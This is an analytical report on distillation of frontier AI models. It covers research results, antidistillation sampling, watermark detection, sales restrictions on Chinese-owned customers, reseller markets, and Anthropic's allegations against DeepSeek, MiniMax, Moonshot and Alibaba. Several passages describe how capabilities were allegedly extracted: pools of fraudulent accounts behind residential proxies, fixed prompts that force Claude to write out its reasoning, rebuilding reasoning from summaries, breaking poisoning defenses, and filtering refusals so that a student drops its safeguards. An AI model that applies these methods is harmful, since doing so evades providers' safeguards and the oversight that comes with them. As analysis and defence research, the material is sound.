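| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that a small model does better by learning from a large model than by repeating the large model's training, and that learning from the large model takes far less computing power. Even DeepSeek's smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems. The comparison between the two methods leaves out the cost of the teacher model, which DeepSeek had paid for itself. A lab that distils somebody else's model doesn't pay that cost, so the comparison roughly fits its situation.

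*s1* (2025) improved a model's reasoning with only 1,000 examples, selected from 59,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an early Google reasoning model, supplied the worked solutions. Fine-tuning on them raised the AIME score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when software appended the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop, so that it went on reasoning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats this technique as separate from the distilled data, so the rise to 50.0% is the fairer measure of what Gemini's answers contributed.

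On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the student got eight right before fine-tuning and 15 after training on the 1,000 selected examples. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11. A difference of one question is not meaningful, but the larger MATH-500 shows much the same pattern, with scores of 84.0% before fine-tuning, 93.0% with the selected examples, 92.8% with all of them and 90.6% with the random ones. The 58,000 extra examples added almost nothing, at least for this student.

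These results can be reconciled with the 2023 study. A thousand solutions cannot contain much mathematics, so Qwen must have known most of what it needed and learned from Gemini to work at length and check its steps. LLaMA could not make up for missing facts in this way, because careful reasoning cannot produce a singer's name that the model never learned. s1 therefore shows that a thousand answers from a frontier model can bring out abilities the student acquired in pre-training, but not that they can transfer the frontier model's abilities.

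### Distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning

Most experiments stop after fine-tuning, but a serious lab would go on to reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence, using the same mathematical questions for each. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The teachers probably explain much of the difference, since a student has less to gain from a weaker teacher. DeepSeek used R1, built on a base model with 671 billion parameters, while the 2026 paper usually used a Qwen model with 14 billion.

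Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best of all, though they could afford to test this only on students of up to 3 billion parameters. The reason lies in what happens when a model tries a problem repeatedly. If it solves the problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did less than reinforcement learning to raise accuracy on the first attempt, but more to raise the chance of solving a problem within many attempts. The latter gain matters because, when reinforcement learning uses groups of 16 attempts, as with R1-Zero, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the student solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups contain a correct answer. If distillation raises the success rate to 10%, about 81% of them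 do. A nine-point gain in accuracy on that problem therefore gives the student more than five times as many groups to learn from.

Testing a model right after distillation can therefore understate the value of the teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning uses more compute than any other part of training after pre-training, and a lab short of chips would benefit from wasting less of it on attempts that are bound to fail.

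### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the teacher's abilities are roughly an upper limit for the student. Later AIME scores fit this. R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored about seven points below R1, and the s1 student scored 50.0% without the "Wait" trick, against 60.0% for its Gemini teacher. The limit also follows from the training objective, since a student that minimises the loss on everything the teacher writes ends up reproducing the teacher, including its mistakes.

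A lab can exceed the limit by training only on the teacher's better answers. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems, and the lab checks the solutions and discards the wrong ones, the remaining data is better than the teacher's average work. For example, DeepSeek trained Dev3, an intermediate version of R1, mostly on filtered answers from its predecessor, Dev2, and Dev3 beat Dev2 on AIME by about four points. Dev3's training data also contained material from V3, so filtering may not account for all of the difference.

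Reinforcement learning removes the limit more thoroughly, at least where a program can check the result, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether the teacher would have written it. How far a student gets beyond its teacher depends on its base model and on how much reinforcement learning the lab can afford. DeepSeek similarly wrote that progress past the current limits may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation can help a lab get close to the leader, but by itself it offers no obvious way to get ahead.

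### Carry-over to other tasks, and Anthropic's own tests

Public evidence is mixed on whether gains spread to tasks outside the training data. Training LLaMA on general conversations with ChatGPT did not improve its factual accuracy. The s1 student's score on graduate-level science rose from 49% to about 57%, but some of its 1,000 training examples were science questions. Javaheri and colleagues found that distilled students sometimes did worse on GSM8K, a set of simple school math problems, while improving on harder mathematics.

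Anthropic makes a much stronger claim. It says its own research found "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the alleged campaigns collected. It also says that a student distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. That is plausible if the student mainly learns a general method of reasoning, as the s1 result suggests. But the September report does not identify the student or give the number of exchanges or the scores. The company attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek alone, so "fewer" could mean ten thousand or ten million. The student may have been a weak model with much to gain, or one close to what Alibaba or DeepSeek already had.

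According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of that report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on agentic tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. DeepSeek allegedly collected about 1,200 times that many exchanges in a fortnight, but the ratio in transcripts is smaller, perhaps much smaller, because one transcript of a coding session can contain dozens of exchanges. Even so, the threshold suggests that Anthropic thinks a lab could learn something useful from a small fraction of what DeepSeek allegedly took.

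Anthropic also says that the safeguards against misuse of Claude do not carry over to a distilled student. Gudibande and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 2023. Their students' output became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT data, because the students learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. These claims can both be right, because a student that trains on refusals learns to refuse, but a lab that wants only useful answers will filter the refusals out. Some of Anthropic's safeguards are separate classifiers that block requests, and a student cannot learn those from Claude's answers.

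### Making answers harder to learn from

One line of research tries to let customers read a model's answers while spoiling them as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing how the teacher picks its next token. The owner cannot see the rival's student, so it uses a small stand-in model with parameters $\theta$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the stand-in's loss on a task that the owner wants to protect, such as mathematics. One step of training on a token $x$ moves the parameters by a small multiple $\eta$ of $\nabla \log p_\theta(x)$, so the loss on the protected task changes by about

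$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(x).$$

If the product is positive, learning from this token makes the student worse. Computing it separately for every possible token would be very slow. But the product is also the rate at which the token's log probability rises as the parameters move in the direction that increases the loss. The owner can therefore estimate it with two copies of the stand-in, one of them slightly damaged:

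$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)}(x)-\log p_\theta(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Tokens that the damaged copy finds more likely are the harmful ones. The teacher then samples in proportion to $q(x)\exp(\lambda\,\Delta(x))$ instead of its ordinary probability $q(x)$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves its answers unchanged, and raising it adds more poison.

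Poisoning a model's answers also makes them worse for the owner's customers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, used the method's original set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 5,231 school mathematics problems. At moderate settings, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. A company could hardly sell a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy in mathematics. The student's 40% loss also depends on the rival training on whatever it receives. When Libon and colleagues cleaned up the collected text first, the student recovered a significant part of the loss without any extra requests. They argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the rival can make, how many different prompts it has and what the interface lets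 it do.

Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher into a 0.5-billion-parameter student. Poison that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30% hurt the student at first, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of the harm. Only the heaviest dose, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 86%, did lasting damage.

American labs rely more on summarising their models' reasoning. The same researchers tested whether the summaries would be enough for a rival to train on. They had a weak model reconstruct approximate reasoning from the summaries and final answers, and trained a Llama student of 3 billion parameters on the result. After fine-tuning alone, this student did worse than one trained on the full traces, but after reinforcement learning the gap essentially disappeared. They repeated the experiment with Claude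 Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which they had also obtained full traces, and got similar results. Students distilled from Gemini Flash 3.6 were tested only on the summaries. The reconstruction did not have to match the teacher's actual reasoning, as long as it was good enough as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's own tests were more encouraging. According to ai.rud.is, the company fine-tuned base models on transcripts from real use and found that summarising clearly reduced the gain in agentic coding and cyber tasks, with mixed results in biology. Anthropic still described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Javaheri and colleagues cite the same tests as an example of measuring too soon after distillation, so the protection may be weaker than it appeared. But their own results come only from mathematics, and neither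 set of tests establishes what happens when a large lab trains a coding agent on summarised sessions.

Coding agents are probably harder to protect. A session record contains commands, file edits, test results and reasoning, and the owner cannot hide the commands and edits because the customer's computer has to carry them out. A rival that collects full sessions gets a worked example of each task even without seeing the reasoning. For this reason, Javaheri and colleagues expect attacks on agents to be about as practical as attacks on mathematical reasoning, though they did not test this.

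### Identifying a teacher from its student

Reliably identifying a student model's teacher from its outputs would help settle disputes like the one over R1, but it would not show how the developer obtained the teacher's text. In the 2023 experiment, Gudibande and colleagues took their general training data from conversations that people had already posted on public websites, without querying ChatGPT themselves. Their students still matched ChatGPT's habits almost as closely as ChatGPT matched itself. A detector might correctly show that OpenAI's text had reached such a student, but not whether the developer had opened fake accounts or downloaded a public file. DeepSeek has already conceded that the web pages in its training data included OpenAI's answers, so a positive result for R1 would add little.

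Watermarks could work better, and Libon and colleagues list them as a way to identify distilled text after the fact. In a typical scheme, the owner's software secretly favours half of the vocabulary at each step, and the preceding words determine which half. Favoured tokens make up about 50% of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text. A student model that trains on enough watermarked text may inherit part of this bias. If 52% of the tokens in a 10,000-token sample of its output were favoured, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation is half a percentage point and 52% is four standard deviations above the expected 50%.

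An owner could use a different watermark for each group of accounts, so that a match would point to the accounts that supplied the text. That would be much better evidence than style, but the owner must have marked the text before the rival collected it. The watermark might also not survive rewriting. Javaheri and colleagues note that methods based on subtle patterns often fail on rephrased text, and labs rewrite training data for ordinary reasons, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's solutions.

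Even a fairly accurate detector can make many false accusations. If 10 of 100 models were students of a given teacher, a detector that catches 90% of students and wrongly flags 5% of other models would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag four or five. About a third of its accusations would be false. The error rates would also have to come from experiments where researchers know which models are students, and these usually involve small students and a single teacher. Detection is harder for a commercial model trained on web pages, suppliers' data and the work of several teachers. For now, a detector could support account records but not replace them.

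### From small students to a lab near the frontier

None of these student models much resembles the next model of a lab like DeepSeek. The s1 student had to learn from Gemini how to reason at length, but a lab that already trains reasoning models knows how to teach that. Such a lab can also use its own best model as a teacher, as DeepSeek did for R1. How much it would gain from Claude's answers depends on how much better they are than the ones it could generate itself, and none of the experiments above compared the two.

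A strong student also has less to learn from each answer. Suppose a teacher can solve 60 of 100 problems. A weak student that solves ten of those 60 can learn from the other 50, but one that already solves 50 can learn from only ten. The stronger student's developer therefore needs five times as many exchanges to find the same number of useful ones, unless it can tell in advance which problems its model will fail. This may partly explain why the alleged campaigns are so much larger than anything in the experiments.

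There are also reasons to expect larger gains. Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model improved the results, and a frontier lab's base model is far better than any they tested. Such a lab can also do much more reinforcement learning after distillation than a university can afford. The experiments mostly use mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a lab can make progress without a teacher model. Claude's help may matter more in long software projects or open-ended research, where good examples are expensive and automatic checks are weak.

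A lab could reasonably run a large campaign for an improvement of a point or two, because at list prices even many millions of answers cost little compared with training a frontier model. The size of a campaign therefore does not show how much the lab expected to gain from it.

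## The 2025 restrictions on Chinese-controlled customers

Until mid-2024, developers in China could use OpenAI's models fairly easily through proxies, servers outside China that pass requests on, although the company had never officially offered its products there. OpenAI and Anthropic then tightened their terms. OpenAI mainly restricted where its customers could be located, while Anthropic eventually restricted who could own them.

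### OpenAI's block and its identity checks

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described this as enforcement of an existing policy, and reported that Alibaba and Zhipu encouraged the affected developers to switch to the two companies' models. The block was due to begin on 9 July and, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, also covered Hong Kong.

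It did not cover Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft said that nothing had changed for its eligible customers in Hong Kong, whom it served from other regions, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. On the mainland, Azure became the only compliant way to reach OpenAI's models, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Microsoft stopped offering the service to individuals there on 21 October 2024, citing regulatory requirements, but kept it available to companies.

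OpenAI added identity checks for organisations in April 2025. IT Brew (2025) reported that an organisation could verify itself with a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the checks because a small minority of developers deliberately misused its API. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step". It makes mass registration harder, since verifying 1,000 organisations within 90 days takes 1,000 IDs. But the ID doesn't show who owns the company, so a Singaporean manager at a Chinese group's local subsidiary could use their own.

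### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms excluded customers in China, but Chinese groups could still buy Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, ended that. The new rule excludes any organisation controlled through its ownership from a country that Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

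The word "indirectly" matters because large Chinese groups often own their foreign businesses through chains of companies. The 50% test is only one example of control, so Anthropic could presumably also refuse a company in which a Chinese group owned 40% and appointed most of the board. The 50% test does not exclude a California start-up founded and owned by Chinese citizens.

Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that they face this pressure even when operating abroad, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that would serve the Chinese military, or distil it and compete globally with American companies. Distillation is a concern only with customers that develop AI, but the legal argument also covers businesses such as food-delivery companies,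 which helps explain why the rule applies to all Chinese-controlled customers.

Anthropic's restrictions would cost it "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, an executive at the company told the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, put the loss at "several hundred million dollars" in a statement that NDTV quoted. Neither figure came with a time period or a list of lost customers. Semafor also called the rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had introduced a block the year before. The lawyer Nicholas Cook described the rule more precisely to AFP (in a report carried by TRT World) as the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company.

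The best-documented loss of access was at Trae, ByteDance's Singapore-based coding tool. On 4 November 2025, two months after the rule, users of its international version shared an email announcing that Claude was no longer available. Trae promised them the same quality from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Customers in countries that Anthropic serves could still buy Claude from Anthropic directly, so the removal only inconvenienced them. ByteDance lost a selling point and a legitimate source of coding sessions containing Claude's answers. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) reports that Tencent also removed Claude from its own coding tool.

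The table shows who could buy what under the companies' terms.

| Customer | Claude before September 2025 | Claude afterwards | OpenAI's models in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual in mainland China | No | No | No |
| Company in mainland China | No | No | Through Azure only |
| Majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | No | Through Azure, and in some cases from OpenAI |
| Foreign company with a small Chinese shareholder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

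### Microsoft and Google kept selling

Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models in China because the two companies' partnership lets Microsoft set its own sales policy. *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Ford and Hawkins, Bloomberg, June 2026) reported that ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on its AI and cloud services. Tencent, the payments company Ant Group and the delivery company Meituan were also large buyers. Azure's AI revenue in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, growing faster than in any other sales territory.

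Microsoft sells these models to Chinese companies. Under its agreements with OpenAI, it runs them in data centres outside China, in places such as Singapore, because of fears that they could be stolen from one in China. This protects the models' parameters but does not stop customers from collecting their answers, and all four Chinese companies train their own models. Microsoft uses automated monitoring to catch customers who are building competing products, but according to Ford and Hawkins's sources, it does not watch customers in China more closely than others.

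How they use OpenAI's models is unclear. People familiar with their businesses told Bloomberg that much of the spending supports expansion outside China, and Ant said its core products do not rely on external models. But OpenAI has complained privately to Microsoft about distillation. The trade continued despite the complaints, and in November 2026 The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mostly for OpenAI's models.

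OpenAI's policy had a similar gap. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) summarises a July 2026 Financial Times investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies allegedly linked to the Chinese military. OpenAI said it blocks direct access from China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards. Google said its AI services are available in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, and conceded that geographic limits alone do not stop sophisticated users.

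Trae could therefore replace Claude with two other American models on the day it removed Claude. Anthropic's rule made it hard for ByteDance to openly buy Claude, but not frontier models in general.

### What American law required

The companies imposed the restrictions of 2024 and 2025 through their own terms. American law did not require Anthropic to refuse ByteDance's Singapore office or prevent Microsoft from selling to ByteDance in Beijing.

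American export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach a foreign person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the bureau's consistent position was that remote use is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the 2014 opinion depended on whether users download the software. A customer who sends Claude a question downloads only the answer, while the model stays on the supplier's servers.

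The Biden administration had planned to control the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration effectively removed that control in May 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The control would have made little difference here because, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out, it would not reach ordinary API users, since the parameters never leave the company's servers. Also in May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued guidance on access to advanced chips for training models. Under that guidance, a supplier might need a licence if it knew that the resulting model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

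In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The Commerce Department acted as though it did in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. But in late 2025, a Beijing lab that used Claude under a false name was breaking Anthropic's terms and not American export law as the Commerce Department had long read it, although paying with a stolen card would still have been a crime.

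### The reseller market

Many people in China who cannot buy model access from American companies buy it from resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". A reseller passes a customer's request to Anthropic from an account outside China and sends back the answer. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found that these resellers operate openly on sites such as GitHub and the shopping platform Taobao. Their customers include professors, students, hobbyists, tech workers and companies that route internal work through them, but only a few are trying to build a frontier model.

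Resellers usually charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and some charge 10% of the official price or less. At 10%, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each from Opus 4.6 would cost $12,500, compared with $125,000 at list price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they rarely pay full price. Some exploit discounts or split one flat-rate subscription among several customers, and some use accounts paid for with stolen cards.

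Some resellers also cheat their customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one advertised. Qian cites an audit of 17 reseller services by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against about 84% for Google's official service. Substitution is a nuisance for a programmer but a more serious problem for a lab that collects training data, because some of its "Claude" answers may come from Qwen or GLM. A lab can run tests to catch crude substitution, but it would have more trouble catching a reseller that substitutes only occasionally.

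The conversations may be worth more to resellers than the markup they charge. A reseller's server can store every request and answer, including coding sessions that end with a solution a programmer has accepted. Several Chinese developers have claimed that cheap access is only a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from these logs. Qian says nobody has verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom. Some later summaries, including Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, state the sales as fact. Anthropic said in September 2026 that some resellers sell sessions to labs, but it has not published its evidence. Qian also found datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where they came from.

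If labs buy logs, they can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. Checking Anthropic's customers would not reveal this, because the account belongs to the reseller and the questions come from programmers doing real work.

Anthropic can ban a reseller's accounts, but the trade recovers quickly. Different people supply the accounts, operate the servers and find customers, so most of the chain survives when one operator disappears. Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. AI services that have not registered with the authorities are also illegal in China, but small ones usually go unpunished, and she judges that Beijing is not especially motivated to keep its developers away from American models. Each new barrier, including the ID and selfie checks that Anthropic began in April 2026, has also created business for people who sell ways around it.

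### The count of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic gave the first public count of this kind of evasion. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab wanted, according to Anthropic | Evidence specific to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |
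| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Metadata that led to specific researchers |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for less than 1%. The volume of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges proves little on its own, because running thirty benchmarks of 1,000 questions five times would produce as many. The case against DeepSeek therefore rests on two kinds of prompt that a benchmark would be unlikely to require. In some, Anthropic says, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. In others, it asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents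 and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Anthropic does not say over what period, but a programmer with a coding agent could reach that number in a few weeks of ordinary work. This may be why the company looks for the same narrow prompts across many accounts, along with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot's accounts averaged more, at least 3,400 exchanges each, based on Anthropic's statement that there were hundreds of them.

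Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence", using matching internet addresses, metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Like OpenAI's account records, this evidence shows more about who sent the requests than about what the lab did with the answers. Anthropic says it saw more of MiniMax's process because it found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Programmers who wanted the best available model would also have switched quickly, so the prompts are needed to judge whether MiniMax was training on the answers, and Anthropic published none of MiniMax's prompts.

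The public reaction was largely mocking. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article that includes no reply from the three labs, reports the charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each. Anthropic also faced another case over scraping Reddit.

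The charge has some force as an argument about fairness. Both disputes involve a company that allegedly trained a commercial model on text against the wishes of whoever controlled it, and the authors, unlike Anthropic, had not even sold access. But the charge has no bearing on whether MiniMax sent 13 million requests, or on Anthropic's worry that a distilled model would lack Claude's safeguards. Fortune's article also says that Anthropic accused the labs of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic actually complained that they had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

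Qian more usefully objects that Anthropic misread the reseller market by treating it as something the labs had built to extract its models. Anthropic's own account partly supports her, because it describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If those accounts are among the 24,000 in the headline figure, most of the 24,000 belonged to a business with many customers, and the labs may have opened very few of them. The figure of 16 million exchanges would be unaffected if Anthropic correctly separated the labs' requests from everyone else's, but this is difficult to do, and Anthropic does not explain how it did it.

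Anthropic also claimed more than its data support. It wrote that these labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it already supported. But its data count the labs' alleged exchanges and don't measure how much their models improved. The claim is least convincing for DeepSeek, which became well known a year earlier and to which Anthropic attributed the fewest exchanges.

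### What an ownership rule can stop

An ownership rule works well against customers who sign contracts in their own names. A large company needs invoices, support and legal approval, and it can't easily build a product like Trae on accounts that Anthropic might close without warning. The two coding tools dropped Claude, and the revenue Anthropic says it gave up suggests many less visible customers left too.

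The rule does much less against distillation, which is cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 5,000 tokens at Opus 4.6's list price, they would have cost about $2 million in total, roughly a hundredth of the revenue Anthropic says it gave up. Long coding sessions would raise the figure, but even at five times that amount, a lab could fit the campaign into the traffic of a few resellers. The lab also doesn't need reliable service, since it can pause when it loses an account.

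According to OODA Loop's summary of a July 2026 Financial Times report, Ant had given its staff corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, while ByteDance did not provide access but let engineers expense personal subscriptions. The rule covered Ant, and Anthropic had apparently failed to enforce it. Enforcement is harder for personal subscriptions, because those accounts have no corporate owner for Anthropic to check.

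A ban can also make distillation harder for the supplier to detect. When a Chinese group buys openly, the supplier knows which traffic belongs to it and can look for signs of distillation. After a ban, the same engineers may return as scattered individuals or through a reseller, and the supplier has to work out who they are. OpenAI's looser policy kept some Chinese groups visible, and when OpenAI suspected distillation by Alibaba-affiliated users in June 2026, it could suspend their access and report them to the US government, although they already had the model's answers.

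## Alibaba: Claude as a teacher and as a research tool

In a letter dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. The letter was addressed to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which was about to hold a hearing on AI. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters story based on the letter, reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that White House officials also received the accusation, and that the alleged targets were software engineering and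 agentic reasoning, which means reasoning during long tasks with tools.

Anthropic had not named Alibaba in February. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled GPT-5 and several Claude models to improve its own models' software engineering, customer-service dialogue and creation of images and characters. Their sentence on this doesn't give the number of exchanges. It lists "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet" without version numbers, so readers can't check the dates as they can for DeepSeek.

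In the letter, Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it does not offer publicly. But Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview, and that Alibaba had targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus transcripts alone could hardly have brought Alibaba to Mythos Preview's level, though it could get closer by following distillation with reinforcement learning or by using Claude to speed up its own research.

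### Why the two counts differ

Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba was more than five times the one in the letter. The daily averages in the table are based on the assumption that the September count covers all of May, June and July.

| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
| Exchanges | Over 28.8 million | Over 151 million |
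| Average per day | 640,000 | 1.64 million |
| Accounts | Almost 25,000 in total | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool of unstated size |
| Busiest day | Not reported | Nearly 3 million exchanges, from more than 3,500 accounts |

Anthropic does not reconcile these figures, but they are compatible if the traffic grew. If the 28.8 million exchanges were spread evenly over the letter's 45 days, about 23 million of them would fall after 1 May and also be in the September count. That leaves 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or 2.3 million a day, which is below the reported peak. Other distributions of the letter's exchanges give 2.2 to 2.7 million a day.

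On this reading, Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the period the letter covers and stayed fairly close to its peak for eight weeks. That is possible but somewhat surprising, since Anthropic had by then identified 25,000 of the accounts and says it bans accounts it links to distillation.

Anthropic may also have improved its attribution. It says Alibaba hid the first pool of accounts behind disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make requests appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. If Anthropic discovered the second pool only then, it could have added requests from May that it had not attributed to Alibaba when it wrote to the senators. The published figures fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

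"Largest" also depends partly on the period counted. Anthropic's total for DeepSeek covers only 14 days and is about a twelfth of Alibaba's. Per day, DeepSeek's alleged traffic was a little over half of Alibaba's average.

### What Alibaba allegedly collected

Anthropic says that Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request, which forced Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before giving its final answer. Customers normally see summaries of Claude's reasoning, which comes in a separate part of the response, but text in the answer itself arrives as Claude wrote it. Reasoning written in the answer may be tidier than the hidden reasoning, but that probably matters little for training, because Javaheri and colleagues found that even reasoning reconstructed by a weak model was nearly as useful as the original when reinforcement learning followed.

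Alibaba then allegedly saved the transcripts and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fixed prompt is better evidence of this than the number of requests. Programmers have used similar prompts to get better answers from models without built-in reasoning, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 can reason without them. A programmer who only wants working code also gains little by paying for pages of extra text.

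Anthropic does not explain how it knows what Alibaba did with the transcripts. It may have learned this from Alibaba's own use of Claude for engineering. An engineer who asks Claude to repair a data-processing script has to show it the script, which may contain the name of the model being trained. Such evidence would be much stronger than an inference from traffic, but Anthropic has not published any.

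The alleged targets included agentic tasks, software engineering, "long-horizon" tasks and kernel development. A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on a processor, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Two kernels can give the same result at very different speeds, because much of the time is spent moving data around the chip. Writing fast kernels is a rare skill, and it is especially valuable to Chinese labs, which cannot freely buy the best American chips and so have more reason to get the most out of the ones they have.

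Long tasks are hard to learn because small mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors finishes only 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. Claude's transcripts could help a student model because they contain good individual steps and show how a stronger model responds to a failed test by going back and trying something else.

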